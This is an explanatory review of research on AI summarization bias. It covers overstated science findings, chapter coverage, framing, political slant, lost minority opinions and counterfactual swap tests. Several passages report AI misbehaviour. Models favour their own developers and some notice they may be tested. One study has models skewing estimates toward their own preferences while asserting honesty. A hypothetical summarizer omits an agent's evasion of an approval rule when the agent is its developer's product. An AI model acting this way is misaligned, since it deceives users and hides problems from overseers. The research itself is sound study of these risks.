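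In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures changes in wording, not exaggeration. Scientists also generalize in the discussion sections of their papers, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. The objection is reasonable for some of the examples. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT's summary put this in the present tense. Few readers would take away a different message. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, so the share of summaries that would mislead someone is unknown, though presumably lower than 73%. But the objection is weaker when a summary turns a 26-week comparison with a placebo into a general claim that a drug is effective and safe, because that changes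 the meaning as well as the tense.

### Whether newer models still overstate

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 or earlier. Grawitch later tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad conclusions did not reliably appear. But he used only one article, and he presents the result as an anecdote.

The closest test of 2026 models concerns a harder task, in which a system searches the web, reads many documents and writes a long report with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence,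 where 3 or more meant materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions by OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family of models in the earlier study, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

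These percentages depend on a language model's judgment, and some of the overstatement may come from models not reading their sources. One of the GPT-5.6 models opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A model that summarizes a single document may do better, because the text is already in its prompt and there are fewer conflicting findings to reconcile. The percentages in Peters and Chin-Yee's study therefore do not carry over to current models, but these models still tend to state conclusions more firmly than the evidence supports, at least when they combine several sources.

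### Which parts of a source reach the summary

Checking coverage is easier when the source has numbered parts. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 5,400 summaries of 150 novels. Each model summarized every novel four times, with or without the full text in the prompt and with or without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and Hicke and colleagues compared the results with the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia. The matching was good but imperfect, scoring 80 out of 100 on four novels that two people had matched by hand, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches.

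The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters. Models given the full text skipped 27% on average, and models given only the title and author, which had to rely on what they retained from training, skipped 42%. Averaged over all four prompts, GPT-5.4 skipped 17%, fewer than the Wikipedia summaries, while one small model skipped 45%. Some chapters matter little to the plot, so a skipped chapter is not necessarily an omission.

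Most of the models also favoured endings. On a scale where 0 is the start of a novel and 1 is the end, the average sentence in a Wikipedia summary described a point at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages are close, but GPT-5.4 devoted a disproportionate number of sentences to the last part of a novel, while Wikipedia's contributors spread theirs fairly evenly. The preference was stronger when the models had the full text than when they worked from memory. It was also stronger in larger models, so it does not seem likely to disappear as models improve.

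The position of a passage affects how well a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, described models that made too much use of the beginning and end of a long input and too little use of the middle. Hicke and colleagues looked for a similar cause in one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9b), by examining its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the summary sentence described in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figure was 25% to 33%. This model seems to have trouble finding the right passage in a long book, though four novels are a small sample.

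Wikipedia's contributors are only one possible standard, and the ending of a novel may deserve extra space. Emphasizing the ending could do more damage in other kinds of text. The server log has the approval rule in line 2 and the evasion in line 5, so a summarizer that concentrated on the last three lines would lose both. Hicke and colleagues did not study whether models also emphasize the ends of logs.

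### Do people do any better?

People also add things and leave things out, and there is a serious case that models now summarize better than people do. Liu and colleagues review this case and contest it. In several studies from 2023 and 2024, readers preferred models' summaries to human ones or rated the two about equally, and some researchers concluded that little was left to solve in summarization. Other studies found fewer hallucinations in models' summaries than in the human-written reference summaries used as a standard.

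In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues reported that most of the reference summaries in a popular collection of BBC news stories contained material that was not in the articles. The collection's creators had used each story's introductory sentence as its summary and the rest as the source. Journalists have no reason to repeat everything in the introductory sentence later in the story, so many of these "hallucinations" resulted from how the collection was put together. They are weak evidence of how carefully people summarize when asked.

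Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. Annotators who did not know who had written which summary ranked the human one above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, they scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's for coherence. A reader who judges summaries by how smoothly they read could therefore prefer the less faithful one, which may explain some of the earlier results.

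When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, as the no-addition test requires, people scored below the average of the five models on just one collection, which was science news. The instructions for that collection had invited writers to explain technical terms.

Medical studies are less consistent. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than a model's for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and completeness (4.16 against 4.00). *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study of radiology reports and clinical records in which models' summaries were as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians added slightly more unsupported material than GPT-4 but left less out. If that result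 holds more widely, replacing a human note-taker with a model would reduce unsupported additions but increase omissions, which are harder to catch.

### How current models do on the two tests

Strong models often pass the no-addition test when the question is narrow and the answer is in a document they have been given, as GPT-5 did with the cancer papers. They do not pass it reliably when a finding comes with conditions, because they tend to state the finding without them. A fact-checker who looks only for invented names and numbers will miss these omissions.

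Current models do not reliably pass the fair-coverage test either, and here there is less reason to expect better models to solve the problem. Even the strongest models have shown uneven coverage, and experts themselves disagree about some of the choices involved. The most encouraging result is the medical prompt that eliminated major omissions from 25 notes. It worked because doctors know what a medical note is for and could write most of that down in advance. Someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar log usually can't do that, because they are asking in order to find out what is in it.

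## Studies of framing and of whose views survive

Framing is harder to measure than additions or omissions, because annotators first have to agree on what a slanted sentence looks like.

### How often summaries are framed

Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark for framing from 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. A linguistics expert labelled 320 of them by hand, consulting a second expert when in doubt. The majority labels and the expert labels agreed with a kappa of 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

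The expert labels also served to correct the votes. Of the summaries that the models flagged as framed, the experts considered 77.8% framed. Of those that the models did not flag, the experts considered 16.3% framed. If the models flag a share f of some group of summaries, the corrected estimate is

framing rate = 0.778 × f + 0.163 × (1 − f)

For example, if the voting models flag 40 of 100 summaries, the estimate is 0.40 × 0.778 + 0.60 × 0.163, or about 41%. The estimate can't fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8% for any system. The formula also assumes that the voting models err at the same rates on every topic and with every writer, including the BBC's journalists, although all 320 expert labels were for summaries written by models.

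By this measure, about 53% of the BBC's summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of its summaries of health and science news. The larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, often exceeded these rates. Systems with extra training on the BBC's summaries had rates 7.8 to 19.3 percentage points lower than the same systems without it. So how much a model frames seems to depend partly on the examples it was trained on.

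The benchmark shows that some models write more heavily framed summaries than BBC journalists do, but it doesn't establish where the framing comes from. Only the summaries were labelled, not the articles, and if an article consists mostly of one politician blaming another, a faithful summary will assign blame too. The comparison with the BBC's summaries helps a little, since they concern the same stories. However, each of those summaries is the article's opening sentence, and a model may have picked up an accusation that appears later in the article. The systems tested are also old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the Claude models of 2024 or earlier.

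### Comparing articles with their summaries

To find out whether a summarizer changes the slant, researchers have to rate the source and the summary on the same scale. Xia, Batorski and colleagues did this in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) for 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. They collected summaries from the summarizers built into three web browsers and had GPT-5.2 rate the articles and summaries for political slant and emotion.

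When the browsers changed an article's slant, they usually reduced it. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral summary. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a calmer summary, and only 2.3% of the others got an angrier one. This is nearly the opposite of what the BBC benchmark seems to suggest. The models are newer than those in the benchmark, and many of the American articles had more slant to remove.

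Older models seem to have changed the tone in both directions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of interviews and Amazon product reviews with the originals and found that most models changed the tone between positive, neutral and negative in 14.5% to 16% of cases. In the interviews, neutral passages became negative about as often as negative ones became neutral.

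The browsers' real effect may be smaller than these figures. When Xia and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's ratings of slant with people's, the model was right 80% of the time. Some articles labeled slanted were therefore probably neutral, and correctly rating their summaries as neutral would look like a reduction in slant. A summary also gives a rater fewer words in which to detect slant.

The reductions were uneven, though, and errors of this kind don't obviously explain why. The table gives the percentage of articles in each group whose summary was more neutral.

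| Articles | Chrome | Edge | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 30 | 34 | 21 |
| Right-leaning | 28 | 53 | 19 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 40 | 53 | 31 |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24 | 24 | 20 |

Xia and colleagues read a sample of the articles and suggest that writers may express the two attitudes to Republicans differently. For instance, praise might consist mostly of adjectives, which a summary drops, and criticism mostly of reported events, which it keeps. Whatever the reason, a summarizer can make individual articles more neutral and still make a reader's news as a whole more one-sided. The sample contained 835 articles favourable to Republicans and 4,203 hostile ones, a ratio of about 5 hostile to 1 favourable. After the average reductions of 41.2% and 22.6% respectively, the ratio is about 6.6 to 1, leaving aside neutral articles whose summaries took a side.

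### Three studies, three directions

Other researchers have looked for political slant without rating the sources on the same scale, and their results conflict. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models summarize 20,344 American news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. For each article, a model wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into groups, to tell the partisan summaries from the default ones, and calculated

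P = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)

If P is negative, the Democratic summaries are harder to tell from the default ones, which suggests that the default leans Democratic. P averaged −2.83 percentage points. It was lowest for Google's PaLM-2 on guns, at −9.49, and averaged almost zero for another model, Vicuna. One default summary of a story about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico mentioned an "urgent need for gun control", in much the same words as the Democratic version.

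The classifiers had trouble with both kinds of partisan summary. In a longer version of the study, Vijay and colleagues report average accuracies of 55.45% for Democratic summaries and 57.99% for Republican ones, when guessing would score 50%. A negative P also has other possible explanations. The articles came from Google News, and if they leaned Democratic, a faithful summary would too. Or the models may have exaggerated more when imitating Republicans, which would make those summaries easier to spot even if the default ones were neutral. All four models date from 2023.

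Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that summaries tended towards the centre instead. They asked nine newer models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of 1,000 articles. The sample was balanced between articles that AllSides, an American company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre and right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. When the prompt asked for a centrist summary, Gemini labelled it centrist 89% to 97% of the time. GPT-5 produced a left-leaning summary when asked 89% of the time and a right-leaning one 61% of the time, while the open models produced a right-leaning one at most 17% of the time. Most of the summaries that missed the requested leaning were labelled centrist.

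When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, Gemini's label for the summary matched the article's AllSides label in only 38% to 44% of cases. The low match rate is mostly due to Gemini's weakness as a judge, so it isn't strong evidence that summaries lose the leaning of their sources. Gemini's labels for full articles agreed with AllSides with a kappa of 0.205, which means agreement on about 47% of articles if the three labels are equally common. An exact copy of each article would therefore have scored around 47%, only a little better than the summaries. Gemini also labelled too many full articles as centrist, and it may have done the same with summaries.

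Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, used a different classifier and found little centrist content in model summaries. They gave 13 open models groups of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left, centre and right. The classifier rated 4% to 22% of the summaries' content as centrist, compared with 33% for an even split. Ten of the models leaned right, and Google's largest Gemma model leaned right the most.

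Combining several articles differs from summarizing one, but the classifiers probably explain much of the disagreement. One seems to label almost every text centrist, while the other labels almost none that way. Running both on the same summaries and their sources could settle this. Until someone does that, the direction in which models slant political news remains uncertain, and the browser study is the best evidence because it measured both the sources and the summaries.

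Huang and colleagues also tested whether four prompts asking for fairness would help. The prompts changed the political balance of some models' summaries, but none made much difference to how well the summaries preserved the sources' attitudes to the people and organizations they discussed. As a side effect, summaries from all three families of models named fewer of those people and organizations.

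### Whether the centre is neutral

If a summarizer reliably moves partisan articles to the centre, whether this makes it neutral depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose an editorial calls a new border law cruel and urges readers to vote out the senator who wrote it. The summary "The article discusses the effects of a new border law" is fine for someone who wants to know that the law exists, but it omits the main point for someone who wants to know the newspaper's opinion. The summary fails the fair-coverage test, because the editorial gave most of its weight to its judgement of the law. Likewise, if a public inquiry blames a ministry for several deaths, a summary that leaves out the blame is calmer but less faithful to the report.

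There is a reasonable case for toning the news down, since Xia and colleagues cite evidence that partisan news polarizes people and that negative reporting drives many of them away from news. But they also point out that tone and emphasis convey how urgent a story is, and that some scholars think they make a journalist's bias easier to see. A reader who notices an article's angry tone can allow for it. If a summarizer makes the tone impartial, the reader still gets the outlet's selection of facts but no longer has the tone as a reason for caution.

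The centre is also a political position, and it differs between countries. An article about public healthcare that AllSides would place in the American centre could count as right-wing in Britain.

Attribution avoids much of the difficulty. Writing "The editorial calls the law cruel" preserves the judgement without endorsing it, and serves both kinds of reader. Researchers have also had some success getting models to keep a source's moral wording. But a summarizer that attributes opinions still has to choose which ones to include, and this choice matters most when the source contains hundreds of them.

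### Minority opinions

Summaries of many people's opinions can lose some of them entirely. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, studied three debates about COVID-19 and found that summaries similar to the sources' opinions did not necessarily cover their full range.

Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, measured the problem for product reviews. They scored sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and compared the average score of a product's reviews with that of its summary. CopyCat, a system from 2020, had an average gap of 0.29 and tended to make good reviews sound even better. The gap was 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for summaries from professional review sites. It was 0.15 for a model that Lei and colleagues trained with a reward for matching the balance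 of the reviews. A small gap doesn't prove that minority views survive, though. If half of the customers love a product and half hate it, the reviews average about 0.5, and a summary that calls the product mediocre might have the same score.

Strong models now do better at reporting disagreement, at least when the prompt asks them to combine different views. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey et al., 2026) used critics' film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on how clearly they showed these disagreements. GPT-5's summaries scored 6.66, while those of two small Llama models scored 3.25 and 1.18. The small models often reported only the majority's view or produced incomplete text.

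The small models' scores rose to 6.79 and 6.42 when they no longer had to combine the reviews. A larger model extracted each critic's verdict on each aspect, a formula merged the verdicts, and each small model put the result into words. The formula chooses the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics taken together. This is also a rule about whose views count, but people can read and dispute it.

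Losing opinions does more harm in a public consultation, where officials may read only the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing such opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two of the study's questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought most people would disagree with them. A small model trained on people's ratings then scored how well a summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

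Every summarizer represented the self-described minority less well than the others. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Between randomly chosen groups it was 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 on most of the study's measures.

People who feel that they are in a minority are often wrong. One wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, but many others had written the same. So the researchers also used software to pick out the roughly 10% of opinions with the most unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. These opinions also did worse, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, although the two minorities hardly overlapped.

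Readers wouldn't expect a summary of 1,000 opinions to mention the kombucha, so part of that gap is unavoidable. The gap for people who feel outnumbered is harder to excuse, because their opinions often weren't unusual. But they tended to write less confidently and clearly, and the scoring model may have underrated how well the summaries covered vague opinions. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48).

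The study tested whether the order in which the models read the opinions mattered and found no meaningful effect. Its introduction nevertheless lists order among the sources of bias, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats this as a concern.

Participants may not notice when a summary drops opinions. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarizes comments from council meetings and cites each comment it uses. Afterwards, 46% agreed that their own voice is heard in local government, up from 28%. A summary that left out unpopular comments might have had the same effect, despite the citations.

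### One person's account

Summaries can also misrepresent a single speaker. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists on interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. To protect the speakers' privacy, they used only models they could run on their own computers, three small ones from the Llama and Qwen families.

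One Black speaker described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with white people. A summary presented this as a "hatred for white people". The interview included every event behind that phrase, but the model invented the attitude. Another man talked about doing well at school before family troubles and addiction. The summary left out the school years and described his whole life as revolving around addiction.

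Other summaries erred by leaving out painful events. Three psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full repeatedly commented on this. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted the death of the speaker's brother, and a woman's long account of childhood sexual abuse was omitted entirely. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training might explain the second case, because it discourages models from writing about such subjects. The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as themes. Some of this optimism was probably due to the prompt, which asked them to focus on how the speaker finds meaning in life.

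These examples don't show how often such errors happen, and larger models might make fewer of them. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that most of the measured differences between groups of speakers were small, and the differences also varied by model. The psychologists rated one model's summaries as more accurate for white speakers, another's as more accurate for Black speakers, and the third's as equally accurate for both. The findings still matter for texts like asylum interviews, which are also long personal accounts of painful events. The official who reads the summary of an interview has to judge the speaker's attitudes and motives.

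In a further test, Subbiah and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that gave the speaker's race and gender. When the sentence described the speaker as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness among his values, although the interviews had not changed.

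## Experiments that change one detail that should not matter

In a swap experiment, researchers change one detail that should not matter, such as a person's gender or a politician's name, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. Subbiah and colleagues ran a simple version of this when they added the speaker's race and gender to their prompt.

Changing a single detail avoids the main difficulty with the studies of political slant, which is that a slanted summary may just reflect a slanted article. If summaries of the same article become gloomier when only the politician's name changes, the rest of the article can't be the reason. Researchers also don't have to agree on what a fair summary would contain, only that the detail should make no difference.

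A summarizer passes the independence test for a given detail if

P(y | x) = P(y | x′) for every possible summary y

where x and x′ are versions of the source that differ only in that detail, and the comparison ignores the swapped words themselves. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, adapts this condition from a definition of fairness for simpler outputs, such as insurance premiums.

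### Why one summary can't reveal a tilt

The condition is about probabilities, and a single summary doesn't show how probable it was. Suppose someone runs the server log through a summarizer 100 times with the agent labelled as a competitor's product, and 10 of the summaries leave out the approval rule. When the agent is labelled as a product of the summarizer's own developer, 40 out of 100 do. If switching to the developer's label never prevents an omission, it caused about 30 of those 40. But nobody can tell which 30, because the summarizer sometimes leaves the rule out under the competitor's label too.

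Comparing one summary per label isn't enough either, because two runs on identical logs can differ by chance. Researchers need to compare many runs or many sources and look for differences that consistently go in the same direction.

### Swapped politicians

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped politicians' names in news articles from 2020 and 2021. They used 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced the name with the other man's, Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and ran the original and altered versions through four summarizers that predate ChatGPT.

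The three abstractive summarizers named Trump less often than they named the other presidents in the same articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about him. Nearly all the summarizers associated Biden more strongly with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

The error about Biden probably comes from the training data. The abstractive summarizers learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time. Zhou and Tan decline to call the summaries anti-Trump. A summarizer can therefore fail the independence test because of what it learned about a name, without favouring anyone.

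The fourth summarizer copied sentences from the articles without rewording them, and its summaries changed least. They still changed somewhat, because it sometimes picked different sentences after the names were swapped.

It is unclear how much these differences would matter to a reader. With so many articles, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, and Zhou and Tan's paper gives their directions but leaves their sizes to the published code. The swap is also imperfect, because an article about Trump's impeachment with Biden's name in it contradicts much of what a model has learned, and that contradiction may cause some of the changes.

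### Swapped care records

Rickman's experiment used short descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in London, so the texts didn't depend on anyone's fame. Rickman produced a male and a female version of each.

Changing only a person's gender or race in a text is difficult. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out, and a program that swaps "black" and "white" to change someone's race must not alter "White House". That paper uses fixed rules for its swaps, partly because a language model might introduce other changes. Rickman did use a language model, Llama 3, but kept only the pairs whose sentences matched in number and word count, not counting words like "man" and "woman". Rickman also removed records that would not describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those mentioning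 a mastectomy or domestic violence.

That left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions of each record with six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, date from 2019 and served as a baseline. The other two were small open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure, while Gemma showed the most differences. The table shows how many times some words appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

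| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The large difference for "text" arose because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person ("Mr Smith has care needs"). The summaries with indirect openings were often vaguer too. One man's summary reported a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the summary of the same record with a woman's name mentioned only her "current situation" and her healthcare needs. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

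The differences in health content were modest overall. Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems in the men's summaries and about 8% more for mental health problems. "Disabled" appeared in very few summaries of either men or women. But care services are supposed to go to the people who need them most, and Rickman argues that a care worker who read these summaries might judge a woman's needs to be smaller than those of an otherwise identical man. The study didn't test this on care workers.

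Rickman searched all four models' summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the corresponding record, and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. The differences came mainly from what Gemma left out or described vaguely, so its summaries could do well on the no-addition test and still fail the independence test.

Measuring tone was also difficult. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09), although both programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men. Word counts are a cruder measure, but anyone can check them.

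Both newer models are small and now old, and the records were at most 500 words long. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. So although Llama 3 passed this test on one kind of text, it might not pass on others.

### Harmless edits as a control

A language model may change its output after almost any edit, which makes swap experiments harder to interpret. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded a sentence without changing the gender. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

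They then rechecked an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, comparing each effect with that of a rewording that changed about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Without such a control, someone who counts how often a swap changes the output can easily mistake general instability for prejudice.

But some effects remain after this control. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, because the errors went in a consistent direction. Rewording also changes a model's answers, but there is no reason to expect those changes to all go the same way.

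Rickman's study has no rewording control, so the direction of its results is important. If Gemma were merely unstable, "unable" would appear about equally often for men and women over thousands of summaries. Rickman corrected for the large number of words tested and found similar differences in a second set of about 400 invented records. The effect therefore seems to come from the gendered words. The experiment can't separate the idea of a woman from the words that express it, such as "Mrs" and "she", as Yang and colleagues would add, but this makes little difference to a woman whose care depends on the summary.

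### Summaries written for a particular reader

The experiments so far changed a detail about the person in the text. Changing the intended reader raises a different question, because a good summary should depend on who will use it.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for readers in different legal roles. The roles were judge, prosecutor and defence attorney for criminal cases, and judge and an attorney for each side for private disputes. Another prompt asked for a summary without naming a role.

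The prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the legal role, so this was not a clean swap. The prompt for judges mentioned their duty to be impartial. The one for defence attorneys requested arguments that support the client and rebuttals of likely counterarguments, so it isn't surprising that the model supplied them. Cho and colleagues based these instructions on Swiss law, which requires prosecutors to consider evidence on both sides and expects defence attorneys to argue for their clients.

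More surprising is how little the slant appeared in the choice of facts. Cho and colleagues used language models to list the facts in each decision, label them favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and check which ones each summary included. They then calculated

favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

The summaries for defence attorneys scored 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which model did the labelling. At 0.041, a summary that included half of the unfavourable facts would include about 54% of the favourable ones. Summaries from the prompt that named no role scored slightly higher, at 0.047 and 0.048. All these figures varied a lot between versions of the measurement. The results do not show that naming a role made the choice of facts more partisan.

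The summaries differed more clearly in how many facts they included and in how they read. In criminal cases, o1 wrote 670 words on average for defence attorneys and 337 when the prompt named no role. Yet across both models, the summaries for defence attorneys contained fewer of the facts, presumably because much of the space went to argument. Three people with legal training rated summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's summaries for defence attorneys favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those for prosecutors. Only five of the ten cases were criminal, and the raters agreed only moderately, but the gap is large. The slant they noticed seems to come more from wording and argument than from the balance of facts.

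This kind of tailoring isn't a failure of neutrality when the reader's role is part of the summary's purpose, because the independence test concerns only details that should not matter for that purpose. A defence attorney who asks for arguments that help a client, and knows that the summary contains them, isn't misled. The same holds for an expert whose summary skips the basics.

Tailoring becomes a problem when it affects someone who didn't ask for it. The attorney may forward the summary to a colleague who takes it for a neutral account of the judgment, or another program may use it as the basis for a legal brief. A model may also infer the reader's role from earlier conversations and adjust its summaries without being asked. Cho and colleagues call this "stakeholder drift bias" and expect it to grow as chatbots store more information about their users, though they didn't test it.

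A summary that favors a partisan reader's side can still serve that reader badly. An attorney preparing for trial, for example, needs to know the worst facts of the case because the other side will bring them up. Adapting a summary to what readers need to know is different from adapting it to what they would like to be true, and a prompt that mentions only the reader's role doesn't specify which one they want.

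### Models discussing their own developers

The independence test also covers a change of summarizer, and two summarizers might differ because they come from different developers. Two studies from 2026 examine whether models favour their own developers, but they test discussion, estimation and grading rather than summarization, so they can't show how common any such bias is in summaries.

Finke and Casper could not simply swap company names, because a news story about xAI's chatbot Grok makes little sense with another company's name in it. So they compared how models from different companies discussed the same stories. Other models scored each response from 1 to 5 on its language, its position and its completeness, with higher scores for responses that were kinder to the company in the story. The average of the three is Y in

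Y = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ + νₜ + θ·χ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how favourably model i discusses companies in general, and βⱼ is how favourably models in general discuss story j. The terms γₖ and νₜ are the corresponding effects of the judging model and the prompt, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The variable χ is ½ if the story is about the model's own developer and −½ if it is not.

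The interaction term θ is the extra favour a model shows its own developer, after allowing for everything else in the formula. Suppose Grok is lenient about every company, and the stories about xAI, its developer, are mild enough that every model is lenient about them. Grok's scores on those stories will then be high even without any extra favour, in which case θ is zero. It is positive only if Grok's scores for xAI are higher than those two facts would explain.

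Finke and Casper rescaled θ to run from −1 to 1. A value of 1 would mean a company's models are entirely favourable to their own developer and entirely unfavourable to all other developers.

| Company | Estimate of θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
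| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the original five-point scale, xAI's estimate is about 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14. A reader of one response would not notice a difference of 0.14, and Finke and Casper stress that detecting effects like these requires a large statistical test. They also argue that the numbers make the effects look smaller than they are, because no usable model could come close to 1.

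For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. DeepSeek's estimate, for example, fell from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro. This may be progress, though most of the differences between models from the same company were within the margin of error. The newer models may also have behaved better because they treated the task as a possible test. Two Claude models mentioned that they might be being tested in at least 23 responses.

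Part of the favouritism may consist of questioning whether a story is real. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models did this in 22% of responses about Anthropic and 9% of responses about other companies. Models often question news from after their training, but the estimates hardly changed when Finke and Casper corrected for this. They don't know why the bias exists. A company might have trained it in deliberately, it might be a side effect of training on the company's own documents, or a model might have developed on its own the goal of protecting its developer.

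This study is closer to summarization than its emphasis on discussion suggests. All but one of the 25 prompts included the full article, two of them asked for a summary, and the completeness score penalized responses that left out unfavourable facts. But Finke and Casper pooled the results of all the prompts, so there is no separate estimate for the two summary prompts. The bias could be weaker in summaries, since condensing an article leaves less room for opinion than advising whether to boycott the company.

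### Identical answers under different labels

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied a broader problem, in which a model's own preferences influence its answer against the user's wishes. In one task, users asked for an accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would get a donation if the number fell on one side of a threshold. For the most biased models, two versions of Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% of estimates fell on that side, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. Claude's reasoning often included assurances that the estimate was honest, although summaries of that reasoning were somewhat more candid.

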